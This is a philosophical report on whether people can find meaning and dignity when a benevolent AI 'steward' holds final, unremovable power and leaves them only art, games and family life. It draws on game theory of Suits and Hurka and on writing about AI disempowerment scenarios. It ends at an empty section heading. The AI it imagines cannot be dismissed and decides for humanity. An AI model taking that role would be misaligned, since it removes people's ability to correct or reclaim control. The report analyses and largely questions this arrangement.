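# Whether freedom limited to art, play and personal life can give people meaning and dignity

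## The arrangement and the objection to it

Some writers on advanced AI describe a future in which a benevolent AI, or several acting together, keeps the peace, runs the economy and sets the long-term course of civilization. The AI leaves smaller matters to people, who make art, play games, fall in love, bring up children and keep their local customs. People who agree on every fact about this arrangement can still disagree about whether such a life can have meaning and dignity, which is a question for moral and political philosophy.

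### The steward and the residents

In this report, "the steward" means the AI that holds final power over large decisions, and a "reserved domain" is an area of life in which people decide and the steward does not. Nobody can dismiss the steward. It decides who may hold weapons, who may build more AI systems, how much energy the world produces, what the factories make, what income each household receives, and whether and how fast anyone settles other planets. People decide whom to marry, what to sing, which god to pray to, how to bring up a child, and when the town holds its fair. The steward also decides which decisions are left to people, because that is itself a large decision.

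Milder designs exist on paper. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, specifies a superhuman system with a narrow constitutional mandate, such as monitoring threats to human survival or checking that states keep to a treaty. National and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not handed up. They can suspend or dissolve the system, and they must renew its mandate at intervals. Under the steward the default runs the other way: whatever people have not kept for themselves belongs to the steward, and no renewal ever comes due. (Rost finds structural failures even in the mild version, on four of six tests of good governance.)

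Suppose too that the steward is honest, competent and kind. The objection is meant to hold even against a perfect steward, so it is separate from many people's doubt that anyone could build one.

Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, three of which resemble this arrangement. Under a "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. A "protector god" hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, who feel like zoo animals and lament it. The steward is most like the dictator, since it is open about its power and people on the whole like it. A critic might suspect that it differs from the zookeeper only in how the residents feel.

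Some people who build AI have described similar futures. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expects in *The Gentle Singularity* that people in the 2030s will still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes. These activities are nearly the same as the reserved domains, but Altman is not proposing a steward, since he wants superintelligence spread widely and society to set its bounds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closer to proposing one when he suggested, with much hedging, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people based on the systems' judgment of what makes sense to reward. The computer scientist Boaz Barak answers in *All Watched Over* (2026) that an AI in that position would be a parent to humanity, which he considers rather close to a benevolent dictator.

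*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect the residents to be comfortable. An AI with overwhelming power could keep humanity in excellent condition with a trivial share of the resources it controls, so even a slight concern for human welfare would be enough. A reply defending the post in the comments puts the chance of human extinction at about 20% and the chance of humanity securing a significant part of the universe's resources at about 2%, with most of the remaining probability on comfortable powerlessness.

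This report uses an invented resident to test the argument. Nerys Pugh is forty-six and lives in a slate town in north Wales. She sings alto in a choir of thirty, climbs in the mountains above the town most weekends, and is raising a nine-year-old son, Ifan. Before the steward took over, she served one term on the town council, which spent most of that term arguing about a flood wall. The council still meets to set the date of the fair and look after the benches, but the steward now manages the river.

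Everything Nerys now decides has low stakes, which here means only that it has little effect on the long-term course of the world. People also call a matter low-stakes when it is small for the person concerned, but Nerys may still have a lot to lose. If she and Ifan fell out for good, civilization would carry on as before, yet it might be the worst thing that ever happened to her. A referendum on joining a military alliance was once the reverse case. It mattered a great deal for the world but little for Nerys, who spent ten minutes casting one vote among millions.

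### Meaning, purpose, happiness and dignity

Happiness is feeling good, or being content with how one's life is going, and a critic of the arrangement can accept that the steward would provide plenty of it. Purpose is a reason to exert oneself toward some end. Nerys has one whenever the choir has a concert in three weeks and the altos haven't learned their notes. Meaning is what makes a life significant or worth caring about, which is distinct from both its pleasantness and its moral goodness. Purpose may be one source of meaning, but a man who spends thirty years suing his neighbour over a hedge has a strong purpose without, perhaps, living a very meaningful life. Dignity is the standing of a person to whom others owe respect as someone who governs their own life. The word has several senses, and people arguing about the steward often switch between them.

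Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to accomplish for a life to be meaningful. Hammerton (2024) describes two positions in a review of *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom's book on life after AI has solved humanity's practical problems. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must produce something of value. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good would not be enough.

A life can feel meaningful without being so. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who float a person in a tank and stimulate the brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. The customer picks two years of experiences from a library, forgets having done so, and surfaces every two years to pick again. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do certain things as well as experience doing them;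 they want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for decades is no sort of person at all; and they want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans construct. In 1989 he added a plainer case, a man who takes pride in his art and his family, unaware that critics snicker at his work, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. Few parents would wish that life on a child, however good it felt. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, surveys criticism of Nozick's argument for other philosophers. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* reports studies in which most people who imagine that they are already in the machine choose to stay, so attachment to a familiar life may explain the refusals better than a love of reality does. This weakens the tank case as proof that reality matters more than pleasure, but the deceived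 husband is still wrong about his own life, whatever he would choose.

Unlike someone in Nozick's tank, Nerys lives in the real world. She sings with thirty real people, the rock is real, and Ifan's affection is his own, so an objection to the steward cannot rest on illusion. The "result machine", a less famous device from the same passage in Nozick, is a closer comparison. It brings about in the world any result that a person would have brought about. The outcome is real and somebody's wishes shaped it, but the person has done nothing. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. The steward resembles a result machine for public affairs. It built the flood wall that Nerys's council might have built, and built it higher and sooner than the council would have.

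### The sandbox objection

Critics compare freedom confined to reserved domains to the freedom of a child in a sandbox, who builds whatever they like while the adults indoors decide whether the family will move house. In *Does meaning require authorship?*, Gervet fears that what people do will stop mattering, not that they will run out of things to do. He asks whether human beings can still be authors of history or will be only its audience. The sandbox objection has four premises and a conclusion.

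1. The steward decides every matter that shapes the long-term course of the world, and people decide only matters within the reserved domains.
2. What people decide within the reserved domains has little or no effect on that course.
3. Real authorship, of a life or of a history, requires decisions that do affect that course.
4. Meaning and dignity require real authorship.
5. Therefore freedom within the reserved domains cannot give people meaning and dignity.

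The conclusion follows if the premises are true. A defender can accept the first two, which more or less describe the arrangement, so the dispute is over the third and fourth. A song written in Nerys's town might spread and change what millions of people care about, which is a minor objection to the second premise, but the steward would still decide whether that change altered anything large.

As they stand, premises 3 and 4 imply that far too many people lack meaning and dignity. Beren (2025) points out in *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* that almost no individual has influence over the course of civilization now, so a handover to AI might change little for most people in practice. A medieval weaver decided nothing about the future of the world, and even Nerys, at the height of her powers, only moved a flood wall. If the premises hold for individuals, the weaver had neither meaning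 nor dignity, which hardly anyone will accept.

The critic can best repair the objection by speaking of people collectively. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future humanity inhabits. This capacity arises from billions of people and countless institutions acting on one another, not from any single office, so the weaver could have a small share of it without noticing. Under the steward, these shares no longer add up to collective control. Beren concedes that the loss would be very bad from the viewpoint of a unified humanity. The two sides dispute whether a loss to humanity as a whole is also a loss in Nerys's own life, and premises 3 and 4 assume that it is.

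Another reply denies that a greater power takes authorship away at all. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that human beings obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics does not coerce anyone's will, and that a superintelligence could likewise order the world while weaker minds still made their own decisions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the steward chose the limits on Nerys's choices and can decide to change them next year, whereas physics makes no such decisions. That difference may matter little for the meaning of a choir concert but a good deal for dignity.

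The dispute matters because writers on AI risk have begun to list a prosperous but powerless humanity among the possible catastrophes. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the state of humanity by its biological survival, its capacity to sustain a civilization, and its agency, which they place on a rough scale from 0 to 1. By agency they mean a practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A world under a perfect steward would do very well on the first two measures and be near zero on the third. If humanity had no realistic way to regain its agency, they would count the loss as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, even if people were "numerous and materially prosperous". They add that this classification depends partly on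 value judgments about which forms of influence matter.

The sandbox objection is one of several ways to supply such a judgment. Barak's case against the benevolent dictator rests instead on checks and balances and on the long record of governments using real threats to take away liberties, and it would stand even if Nerys's life were full of meaning. So if the sandbox objection fails, permanent disempowerment could still be a catastrophe, though for reasons outside the lives of the people who undergo it. Bales makes a similar point in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, where evidence that AI systems would gain vast power does not yet show that humans would lose theirs. The arrangement stipulates that humans have lost power, but a separate argument is needed to show that they would lose meaning as a result.

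### What "real authorship" could mean

Much of the trouble is that "being a cause" covers different wishes. Gervet's examples of people who find meaning in it include a scientist who wants to make the discovery, a teacher who wants to shape the next generation and a founder who wants to build something people need. If a steward makes every discovery first, the scientist can't fulfill that wish, but the teacher may still shape a child.

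For Nerys, authorship could mean facing real difficulty. She does that on a wet rock face, where nobody else's strength will get her up. The philosopher Bernard Suits based a theory of games on difficulties that people choose to take on. Authorship could also mean making a difference to how something turns out. Such differences become hard to find in what Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose needs human effort.

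It could also mean steering her own life. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about people whom an AI "puppets" by watching every move and telling them what to do and say, so that their lives go well but contain no freedom or pride of accomplishment. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on "fun theory", about what would make a long and safe future worth living, discuss a related fear. A steward that keeps out of the reserved domains does not puppet anyone. It is less certain whether Nerys would keep steering her own life with such an adviser always available.

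Being needed is a separate candidate. The choir has four altos and sounds thin with three, and Ifan wants his mother at bedtime, however good the alternatives. The last two candidates are political. Nerys might want a share in public decisions, which she had on the council and now has only over the fair and the benches. She might also want equal standing, with no one able to overrule her at will, and the steward's good character does not obviously give her that.

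In ordinary life, a person can have one of these without the others, whether or not there is a steward. On the council Nerys shared in a decision that would probably have gone the same way without her vote. On the mountain she meets plenty of difficulty, but nobody needs her there. With Ifan she makes an enormous difference to one person. A reply that works against one reading can also miss another. Amodei holds that human purpose does not depend on being the best in the world at something, which may well be true but would be little comfort to someone who missed having a vote. The objection could be right about equal standing and wrong about difficulty, so the following sections test the six readings in turn, starting with difficulty.

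## Games as a whole way of life

Nerys could reach the top of her mountain in four minutes if she asked the steward to send a helicopter. She climbs in the rain instead, and when she slips near the top of a pitch (a rope's length of rock), she goes back down and starts it again. She faces this difficulty only because she turned down the helicopter, so anyone who hopes that difficulty can give meaning to a life inside the reserved domains has to explain why her day out isn't silly. Most philosophers who try begin with Bernard Suits, who taught at the University of Waterloo in Canada and wrote about games for some forty years. He thought such efforts were among the best things people do, and that in a perfect world people would do nothing else.

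### Suits's definition

Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as his example of a word whose instances have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. Suits thought he had given up too soon. Suits's *The Elements of Sport* (1973) breaks game-playing into four parts, which are easiest to see in golf. A golfer wants a ball to end up in a hole in the ground. Suits calls this the prelusory goal (*ludus* is Latin for game) because anyone can describe it without mentioning golf and achieve it without playing, as a child could by dropping the ball in by hand. The lusory means are the permitted ways of getting it there, which in golf come down to hitting the ball with a club. The constitutive rules forbid quicker ways, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway or move it to a better patch of grass. The lusory attitude is the golfer's acceptance of these rules just because there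 would be no golf without them. Winning is a separate goal that makes sense only once all four parts are in place, which is why a cheat can get the ball into the hole but cannot win. Suits also offers a shorter definition of playing a game, which he calls only approximately accurate: "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

An inefficient method is not enough to make an activity a game. In his half of *Games and the Good*, a 2006 pair of essays with Tasioulas on why games matter, the philosopher Thomas Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford the machine he would prefer to use. The farmer is not playing a game, because he never wanted the obstacle. Suits makes the same point in a dialogue. Smith wants to get to C for a good concert, and only a rule stops him from going through B, the quickest route. He asks Jones, who is also setting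 out for C, to sign a petition against the rule, but Jones refuses. Jones has no particular interest in C itself and wants to get there before Robinson without passing through B. He eventually realizes that whoever stopped Smith "must have thought you were in the race".

Smith's petition shows why a defender of the steward cannot treat the limits on people's power as the rules of one large game. Nerys stays out of the helicopter in the way Jones stays out of B, but she stays out of river management in the way Smith does. She joined the council because she wanted the town dry, and she never gave up the river to make some activity possible. The steward's limits therefore cannot be justified on the grounds that the residents are playing by them, though the residents do play games within those limits, under rules they chose.

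Philosophers have objected that Suits's definition includes mountaineering, which hardly anyone calls a game, and leaves out Ring-a-ring o' Roses, which nearly everyone does. Hurka's *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (2019), written for a general audience, defends both results on the grounds that climbing resembles golf in the ways that matter and the nursery rhyme is closer to ballet. Nerys's choir is probably also closer to ballet, so not everything she does for its own sake is a game in Suits's sense.

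John Tasioulas raised a more awkward case: a lawful war looks like a game, because an army that obeys humanitarian law gives up efficient means such as terror bombing. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, a doctoral thesis that draws on Suits's unpublished papers, thinks Suits may have to accept this, but Suits probably doesn't have to. Suits himself observed that nations rule out nuclear weapons because of what else those weapons would do, whereas a runner keeps off the infield only because a rule forbids crossing it. A general who spares a city does so for the people in it, and so lacks the lusory attitude.

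### The Grasshopper's argument

Suits's book *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978) retells Aesop's fable as a Socratic dialogue. The Grasshopper, who has played all summer and will starve in the winter, defends his way of life to two disciples, Skepticus and Prudence. He argues that a prudent person gives up something good, such as leisure, only when something better, such as survival, requires it, and tries to make such sacrifices as rare as possible. Perfect prudence would therefore end the need for prudence, much as perfect preventive medicine would leave nothing to prevent. If people work only so that they can do other things, they can find out what is worth doing for itself by imagining that all the work is finished.

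Yorke collects the conditions that Suits sets for this imaginary world. Machines that respond to thought do everything people now call work. Psychological treatment has cured every disturbance, and everyone gets along. There is no need for government, and no one can come to harm. Good deeds have ended because nobody needs them, and people already know everything, so there is no research left to do. Suits even excludes art, which many of his readers would keep. Game-playing is the only occupation left, and he concludes that it is the "ideal of existence".

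The argument works by elimination, so it fails if anything besides games survives, and love seems to. In Suits's Utopia people can have an ideal sexual partner as instantly as a house, but Nerys's love for Ifan was never a means to something that a machine could deliver sooner. Hurka, who admires the definition more than almost anyone, also rejects the conclusion, because he thinks many other states and activities are as valuable as games. The argument depends heavily on the stipulation that everyone already knows everything. Without it, a person in Utopia could spend a lifetime trying to understand the stars, seeking an answer that no one yet had.

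Suits was inconsistent about whether he was recommending this world. In a later essay he wrote that his Utopia was "logically inevitable" rather than ideally desirable, because the aim of work is to eliminate the need for work, and given enough time it will succeed. He compared Utopia to the medieval Land of Cockaygne, where cooked geese fly into people's mouths, and thought that all Cockaygne lacked was the silicon chip. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, doubts that this inevitability frees Suits from having to defend his Utopia. Suits also called it the ideal and urged people to start designing its games now, which suggests that he saw some value in it.

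The steward's world has many more unsolved problems than Suits's. Ifan still gets unhappy, altos still quarrel, and nobody knows everything. Nerys's life therefore depends less on games than it would in Utopia, and a defender of the arrangement can argue that games are good without claiming that they are the best thing in life.

### Games by default and games by design

People invented golf and chess as games, but in a world of capable machines, other activities become games without anyone designing them. Danaher follows Yorke in calling these "games by default", as opposed to "games by design". For example, one of Suits's Utopians builds houses with hammer and saw, though he could order one by thinking about it, because carpentry takes more skill. He makes the same movements as a carpenter today, but his work is a game because he knowingly chooses tools that machines have made inefficient.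 The work of Hurka's farmer would become a game in the same way if someone gave him a harvester and he chose not to use it.

Danaher says he always pictured a utopia of games as mostly people doing much of what they do now, but for fun instead of from necessity. Yorke objects that Suits must also have wanted games designed as games, since he worried so much about boredom and asked for new games to prevent it.

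Danaher's claim that every activity would also count as a game in a world where machines could do everything seems too broad. Suppose Nerys bakes bread although the steward's bakery makes a better loaf. If she wants good bread on the table, she has chosen the slow way to get it, and the baking is a game by default. In the evening she reads to Ifan, although a machine could do all the voices. If she wants the two of them to read together, a machine offers no quicker way to do that, so she has not put any obstacle in her own way. An activity becomes a game by default only when its goal could be reached without the person doing it, and a good deal of family life does not meet that condition.

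Politics can become a game more easily than bedtime can. Suppose the town council decided to build its flood wall after all, by hand, in a meadow that the steward keeps dry. The members would argue over the design, haul slate, and learn to lay it well enough to hold back a flood that would never come. This would be a game by default, and it might be a very good one, but after a few weeks some of them would probably wonder why they were doing it.

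### Suits's own doubt

Suits has his Utopians ask the same thing. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of their future, which Mitchell quotes at length in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. Some of them decide that if their lives are merely games, those lives are "scarcely worth living". They convince themselves that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, persuade others, and eventually pass laws against using the computers. Over time, Utopia comes to resemble the present, with everyone regarding carpentry and science as vital tasks and games as a way of filling the gaps between them.

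The idea recurs throughout Suits's work. Early in *The Grasshopper* he describes a recurring dream in which everyone alive is playing elaborate games without knowing it, and each person the Grasshopper convinces of this ceases to exist. An unpublished fragment that Yorke found in the Waterloo archive describes a Golden Age whose people are so bored that they adopt unnecessary rules to give themselves something to strive for. They forget that they chose the rules, work their way back to abundance, and are bored again. Suits thought a person really could play without knowing it. In a 1970 article he imagined a businessman, J. B. Lovegold, who has kept a weaker rival in business for a year at some cost to his own profits, and who realizes that he did it because he enjoys the competition.

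Commentators disagree about the ending. Yorke reads it as a choice that Suits had already described in 1967. Most people believe that life is significant and that games are trifling, so learning that life is a game forces them to give up one of those beliefs. Those who still think games trifling may see no reason to continue living, while those who change their minds about games will try to play better. Mitchell reads the vision as a comment on the present that shows how easily people redraw the line between work and play. He adds that after a dozen readings he is still unsure what the Grasshopper means by calling games clues to the future. Allan Bäck dismissed Suits's Utopia as "postmodern babble". Francisco Javier López Frías has treated it as an ideal in Kant's sense, which can guide people even if they don't expect to reach it. In *The Grasshopper's Error*, Kolers (2015) sets out to refute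 the doubt altogether, arguing that the best life is one played as an open-ended role-playing game with other games nested inside it.

The Utopians' despair shows that they felt their lives lacked meaning, not that their lives did lack it. Their cure also begins with a false belief, so it resembles the contentment of Nozick's deceived husband. Unlike his belief, however, theirs becomes true. Once they have banned the computers, a man who fails to build himself a house has no shelter from the rain, so the work really is necessary again.

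The steward's residents could not do what the Utopians did. Nerys can get rid of the bread machine in her kitchen, but she cannot vote to give the river back to the council, because the steward makes the large decisions. If the Utopians were right to despair, her position is worse than theirs, since they could still undo what they had made.

### Why difficulty might have value

Whether they were right depends on how much difficulty is worth when the outcome doesn't matter. Aristotle held that when an action aims at a product beyond itself, the product is better than the action. A ball in a hole is worth nothing, so on his view golf couldn't be worth anything apart from the fun.

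Suits offered a partial reply, suggesting that people play games to realize capacities that ordinary life gives them little or no chance to use. Someone who loves running, for example, might get to run in ordinary life only when they are late for a bus. Nothing in ordinary life resembles golf as a whole, and a good golf swing is useless for any other purpose, so whoever invented golf gave people something new to be good at. This explains what games add, but it doesn't explain why being good at golf should matter.

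Hurka tries to explain that by arguing that difficulty is good in itself. He starts from how people ordinarily judge achievements. Tying one's shoelaces is not an achievement unless a disability makes it hard, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. He attributes these differences largely to how hard the activities are.

His other argument begins with Nozick's experience machine. A person in the machine may believe she is climbing Everest, but she has no real connection with the world. Hurka thinks such a connection is good and comes in two forms. Knowledge is having beliefs that fit the world, and achievement is making the world fit a goal. Knowledge is better when its parts are connected, so knowing one law that explains many facts is more valuable than knowing how many grains of sand lie on seven beaches. Hurka proposes that achievement is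 likewise better when a person reaches many goals as means to a further one.

Hurka gives a simple model, which he admits is artificial. Each goal a person reaches is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal they reached as a means to it. Seven unrelated successes are therefore worth seven units. If Nerys reaches a summit by climbing two rock faces, each with two hard moves, the four moves are worth one unit each, the two faces three each, and the summit seven, for a total of seventeen. If a storm forces her to turn around on the easy path above the second face, she loses the seven units for the summit and is left with ten. Hurka accepts that luck can make this kind of difference. In this model, the value of a climb doesn't depend on whether the summit is worth standing on. All the extra value comes from how the parts of the climb depend on one another. A complicated climb is also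 a hard one, because there are more places to fail.

The lusory attitude adds a further good. Hurka has in mind people who play at least partly for love and accept the rules because they make the game hard. If difficulty is good, then loving it for its own sake is good too, just as it is good to be glad of another person's happiness. He mentions Pete Rose, a baseball player whom many people disliked for how badly he wanted to win. Late in the sixth game of the 1975 World Series, a game his team lost, Rose told the other team's coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game anyone had ever played.

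Hurka admits that complexity does not cover everything that is hard. A weightlifter with worse technique can win by being stronger, and Hurka leaves open why people admire that but not a pie-eating contest. Gwendolyn Bradford, a former student of his, accounts better for brute strength. In *Achievement* (2015) she argues that an activity is difficult when it takes a great deal of effort, and that effort is valuable because it exercises the will, a capacity central to human beings. On this account, the effort that makes Nerys's forearms burn counts even where the climbing is quite simple, though the pie-eater's effort may count too.

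Other philosophers explain the value of games differently. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), describes "striving play", in which people try to win for the sake of the struggle. Twister players have to try to stay upright, although the best part is when everybody falls over. Nguyen thinks much of the value of such play comes from aesthetic experiences, such as the grace of a solution or of one's own movements. Hurka (2022) agrees that these experiences are worth having but questions whether they contribute as much value as difficult achievement does. Tasioulas, in the other 2006 paper, holds that the main good in games is play itself.

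They would disagree about the value of a bad day's climbing. If Nerys spends nine hours cold and frightened on an ugly route and enjoys none of it, Hurka and Bradford can still say that she did something worthwhile, which is harder to say if the value lies in play or in beauty. But none of their theories requires that the summit matter to anybody or that no machine could get there faster, so a steward doesn't make the climb less valuable if it keeps its helicopter on the ground until she asks for it.

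### Where a worthy goal still counts for more

Hurka ends his essay by arguing that games are less valuable than equally difficult activities with good goals. In his view, freeing a nation from oppression is better than winning a high-level chess tournament, in itself as well as in its results. He borrows Derek Parfit's case of a person who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives after his death because of his work, his life has gone better than if the city had been destroyed. Reaching a good goal therefore adds value to the activity of pursuing it. A game cannot have this extra value because its goal is trivial, and Hurka concludes that people should admire Tiger Woods and Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela.

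Hurka applies the point to Suits's Utopia, whose inhabitants could go through every procedure of present-day farming or medicine. If pushing a button would produce the same food or cure the same disease, they would still miss the particular good of feeding or curing someone. The wall in the meadow has the same defect. It might take as much slate and physical effort as a wall that kept a river out of the town, but Hurka thinks the river wall would be the better one to have built.

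This lets critics of the steward make their objection more carefully. They can admit that games are worth playing and still say that the arrangement leaves people only the lesser kind of achievement. It is hard to say how much less that kind is worth, because Hurka compares tasks of equal difficulty and doesn't explain how to compare unequal ones. A hard new route up a cliff might well be worth more than Nerys's less difficult term on the council.

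Hurka also doubts that the loss makes Utopia worse overall. G. E. Moore pointed out that a perfect world, having no pain, could not contain compassion for real pain. It would be strange to want people to suffer so that others could feel compassion, and just as strange for the council to want a flood so that its wall would be useful.

That comparison fits Suits's Utopia better than it fits the steward. Compassion disappears from Moore's perfect world because pain has disappeared. In Nerys's valley the river still rises every winter, and somebody still has to keep it out of the houses. The steward now has that worthwhile task, and the residents have given it up in return for better flood control, which is a smaller gain than the end of floods.

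### Yorke's dilemma and open games

Even if games are valuable, people might not be content to play them forever. Suits imagined Utopia as an endless summer, but worried that it would also be endlessly boring. Yorke turns this worry into a dilemma. If the games of Utopia are like the ones people play now, they will not keep immortals interested. If they are very different, nobody today can know what they would be like, so nobody has good reason to accept that playing them is the ideal of existence.

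Danaher reconstructs Yorke's argument that few familiar games would survive in Utopia. Tic-tac-toe is dull once a player knows the solution, snakes and ladders involves no decisions, and people with unlimited time might exhaust even chess. Yorke also excludes boxing, because no one in Utopia can come to harm, and games of deceit such as Diplomacy, because no one there behaves badly. Suits said only that the other games would be magnificent and that their inventors would be the Einsteins of play. More fundamentally, Yorke thinks that humans have always solved problems because they have needs, and that creatures without needs would be so unlike us that we could not judge their lives.

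Philosophical Disquisitions answers most of these objections. Perfect medicine would repair a boxer's injuries within the hour. Bluffing in Diplomacy is not lying, since none of the players expects the truth. If each game grew dull in time, people could move on to another from an endless supply, and a game that a machine has solved may remain unsolved for human players, who may be unable to grasp the solution. Danaher thinks needs come in degrees. Machines might take care of food and shelter while people still needed friends, status and entertainment, and he suggests that the very rich already live close to this condition. He worries that people may be too good at finding new things to need. Once they no longer had to compete for food, they might compete just as fiercely for status.

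The steward's world is more or less one in which machines meet material needs and people still need one another. The dilemma's worry about boredom is also weaker there, because people are still mortal. Nerys has perhaps thirty good years of climbing left and will not run out of rock in that time. The worry would return if the steward cured ageing. Suits sometimes treated death as necessary to a life worth living, which is hard to reconcile with the endless summer.

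Rust (2024), in *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*, answers Yorke with an idea from Suits's own book. A closed game ends when somebody reaches its goal, while the goal of an open game, such as cops and robbers, is to keep the game going. Rust adds that the players of an open game can keep extending its rules, which creates new moves. He compares this to a novel that several authors write in turn, a comparison taken from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each author has to fit a chapter to what is already there and leave the next one something to work with. The reply is meant to address both halves of the dilemma, since people can judge open games because they already play them, and open games need never run out. Steffen Borge had objected that Utopian games might be intelligible and still fail to capture anyone's imagination. Rust argues that open games could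 keep even an immortal community interested.

Rust's answer to the claim that Utopian games are unknowable is convincing. It is less clear that such games would hold anyone's interest for ever. Players can always add another rule, but they may not always want to, and most children tire of cops and robbers within an afternoon. Adults have kept some games going for much longer. Climbers, for example, have revised their rules themselves for generations. Many stopped hammering metal spikes into the rock, and some made climbing boulders a few metres high a separate sport. An open game thus lets its players shape its history, which partly answers Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that games have no lasting consequences, but it doesn't give them a say in the history outside the game.

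### A whole life or part of one

Danaher made a fuller case for a life of games in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He compares two futures in which machines have taken over people's work. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to stay useful. In a "virtual utopia", they stop trying to be useful and take up activities, above all games, in which little is at stake outside the activity itself. These need not involve virtual reality, and an ordinary football match would count. Danaher prefers the virtual utopia, where he thinks people can still develop skills, friendships and character. His claim is easier to defend than Suits's because it only requires games to be better than a struggle to keep up with machines, not better than love or knowledge.

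Yorke has an objection that applies only to the stronger claim. Suits defines play as voluntary, yet the inhabitants of his Utopia are born into a life made up only of games. They can switch from carpentry to chess, but on Yorke's reading, Suits leaves them no alternative to games except to stop living. Their obstacles are then no longer voluntary, so by Suits's own definition they are not really playing. If that is right, games can be an important part of a life but not the whole of it, because people need to have something else they could do.

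Suits was aware of a milder form of this complaint. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes a passage in which Skepticus protests that people are part grasshopper and part ant, and don't want to be only one of them. The Grasshopper replies that the only argument against his way of life is that, at present, anyone who doesn't work will die. He assumes that only work competes with play, but when Nerys cancels a climb, it is usually because Ifan is ill.

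## Art, love and family

When Ifan has a fever, the steward's clinic can treat it better than Nerys can. It gets the dose right, never dozes off, and could send a nurse who has sat up with a thousand sick children, but Ifan still wants his mother. A climb is valuable largely because it is difficult. Sitting beside a child who can't sleep isn't especially difficult, but Ifan cares who does it. The same is true of much else in the reserved domains, such as a song that an uncle wrote for a wedding or a friend's letter, which a better letter from a stranger would not replace.

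### Why a better parent would not do

Philosophers have found it hard to explain why people refuse substitutes in love. Suppose Nerys loves Ifan for his qualities, such as his jokes and his kindness to dogs. She should then love him less if he turns sullen at fourteen, and she should be willing to exchange him for a funnier boy. If she loves him simply because he is a person, that explains why her love survives his moods, but not why she loves him rather than the boy next door, who is also a person. *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* (2025) argues that neither theory can explain both the constancy of love and its selectivity, meaning the way it settles on one person and not on others who seem just as lovable.

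Niko Kolodny offered a solution in his essay "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003). On his account, Nerys's reason for loving Ifan is that he is her son and they have an ongoing history together. That history would remain if Ifan became sullen, and she would not share it with a funnier boy. Ifan likewise has a reason to love Nerys that would not apply to a stranger with all her virtues and more patience, because the stranger was not there when he learned to swim.

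Harry Frankfurt thought that such explanations reverse the relation between love and value. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he wrote that his children were valuable to him because he loved them, and that his love did not come from noticing their value. He understood love as concern for the good of a particular individual for that individual's own sake, so someone equally good could not be a substitute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) lists whether anything can justify love among the main questions in the field.

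The disagreement affects how much love can contribute to meaning. Frankfurt held that caring about something makes it important to the person who cares, and that a meaningful life requires caring about some things for their own sake. On his view, what Nerys cares about doesn't have to matter to the world. This may be too permissive, because the man suing his neighbour over a hedge also cares a great deal. Kolodny can more easily distinguish the two cases, since he thinks that some relationships are worth valuing and others aren't, however strongly the people in them feel.

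In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Bernard Williams used the term "ground projects" for the commitments that give a person a reason to go on living. These might be political or artistic, but Williams thought they could also be attachments to other people, and could be quite ordinary. He also discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. If the man's reason is that she is his wife and that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, Williams wrote, he has had "one thought too many". A critic who asks what Nerys's evenings with Ifan do for civilization seems to want a similar extra thought from her.

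### How far love answers the objection

Nerys can't start Ifan's childhood again the way a child can rebuild a sandcastle. If she breaks enough promises to him this year, he may stop believing her, and the steward can't put that right. Her decisions about him matter little to the rest of the world, but they have lasting consequences for him, and nobody else could make them as his mother. Premise 3 of the sandbox objection leaves out this kind of authorship because it covers only effects on the long-term course of the world. If Williams was right about ground projects, such authorship is also enough for meaning, and the medieval weaver probably found her reasons for living at about the same scale.

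This answer covers less of family life than it seems to. Parents also teach fractions, earn wages, cook, and keep children out of the river, and machines could do all of that. Ifan needs to learn fractions, but he doesn't need to learn them from his mother. If the steward takes over all these tasks, Nerys will have more time for what only she can do. But chores make up a good deal of any family's history, and some children talk to their parents most easily over the washing-up. A family with nothing it has to do together might have less of a history after some years.

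Love also gives people a stake in matters outside the reserved domains. Anyone who cares about Ifan will care whether the valley floods and whether there is a war when he is twenty, and Nerys can no longer affect either. The steward gives her what she wants if she only wants him to be safe, but not if she wants to protect him herself. That second wish may be more about her than about him.

Having people to love also doesn't determine a person's standing. Enslaved people in the American South loved their children, and nobody thinks this excused the slaveholders. So although love is strong evidence against premise 4 as a claim about meaning, it is hardly any evidence against it as a claim about dignity.

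### Art in a world without trouble

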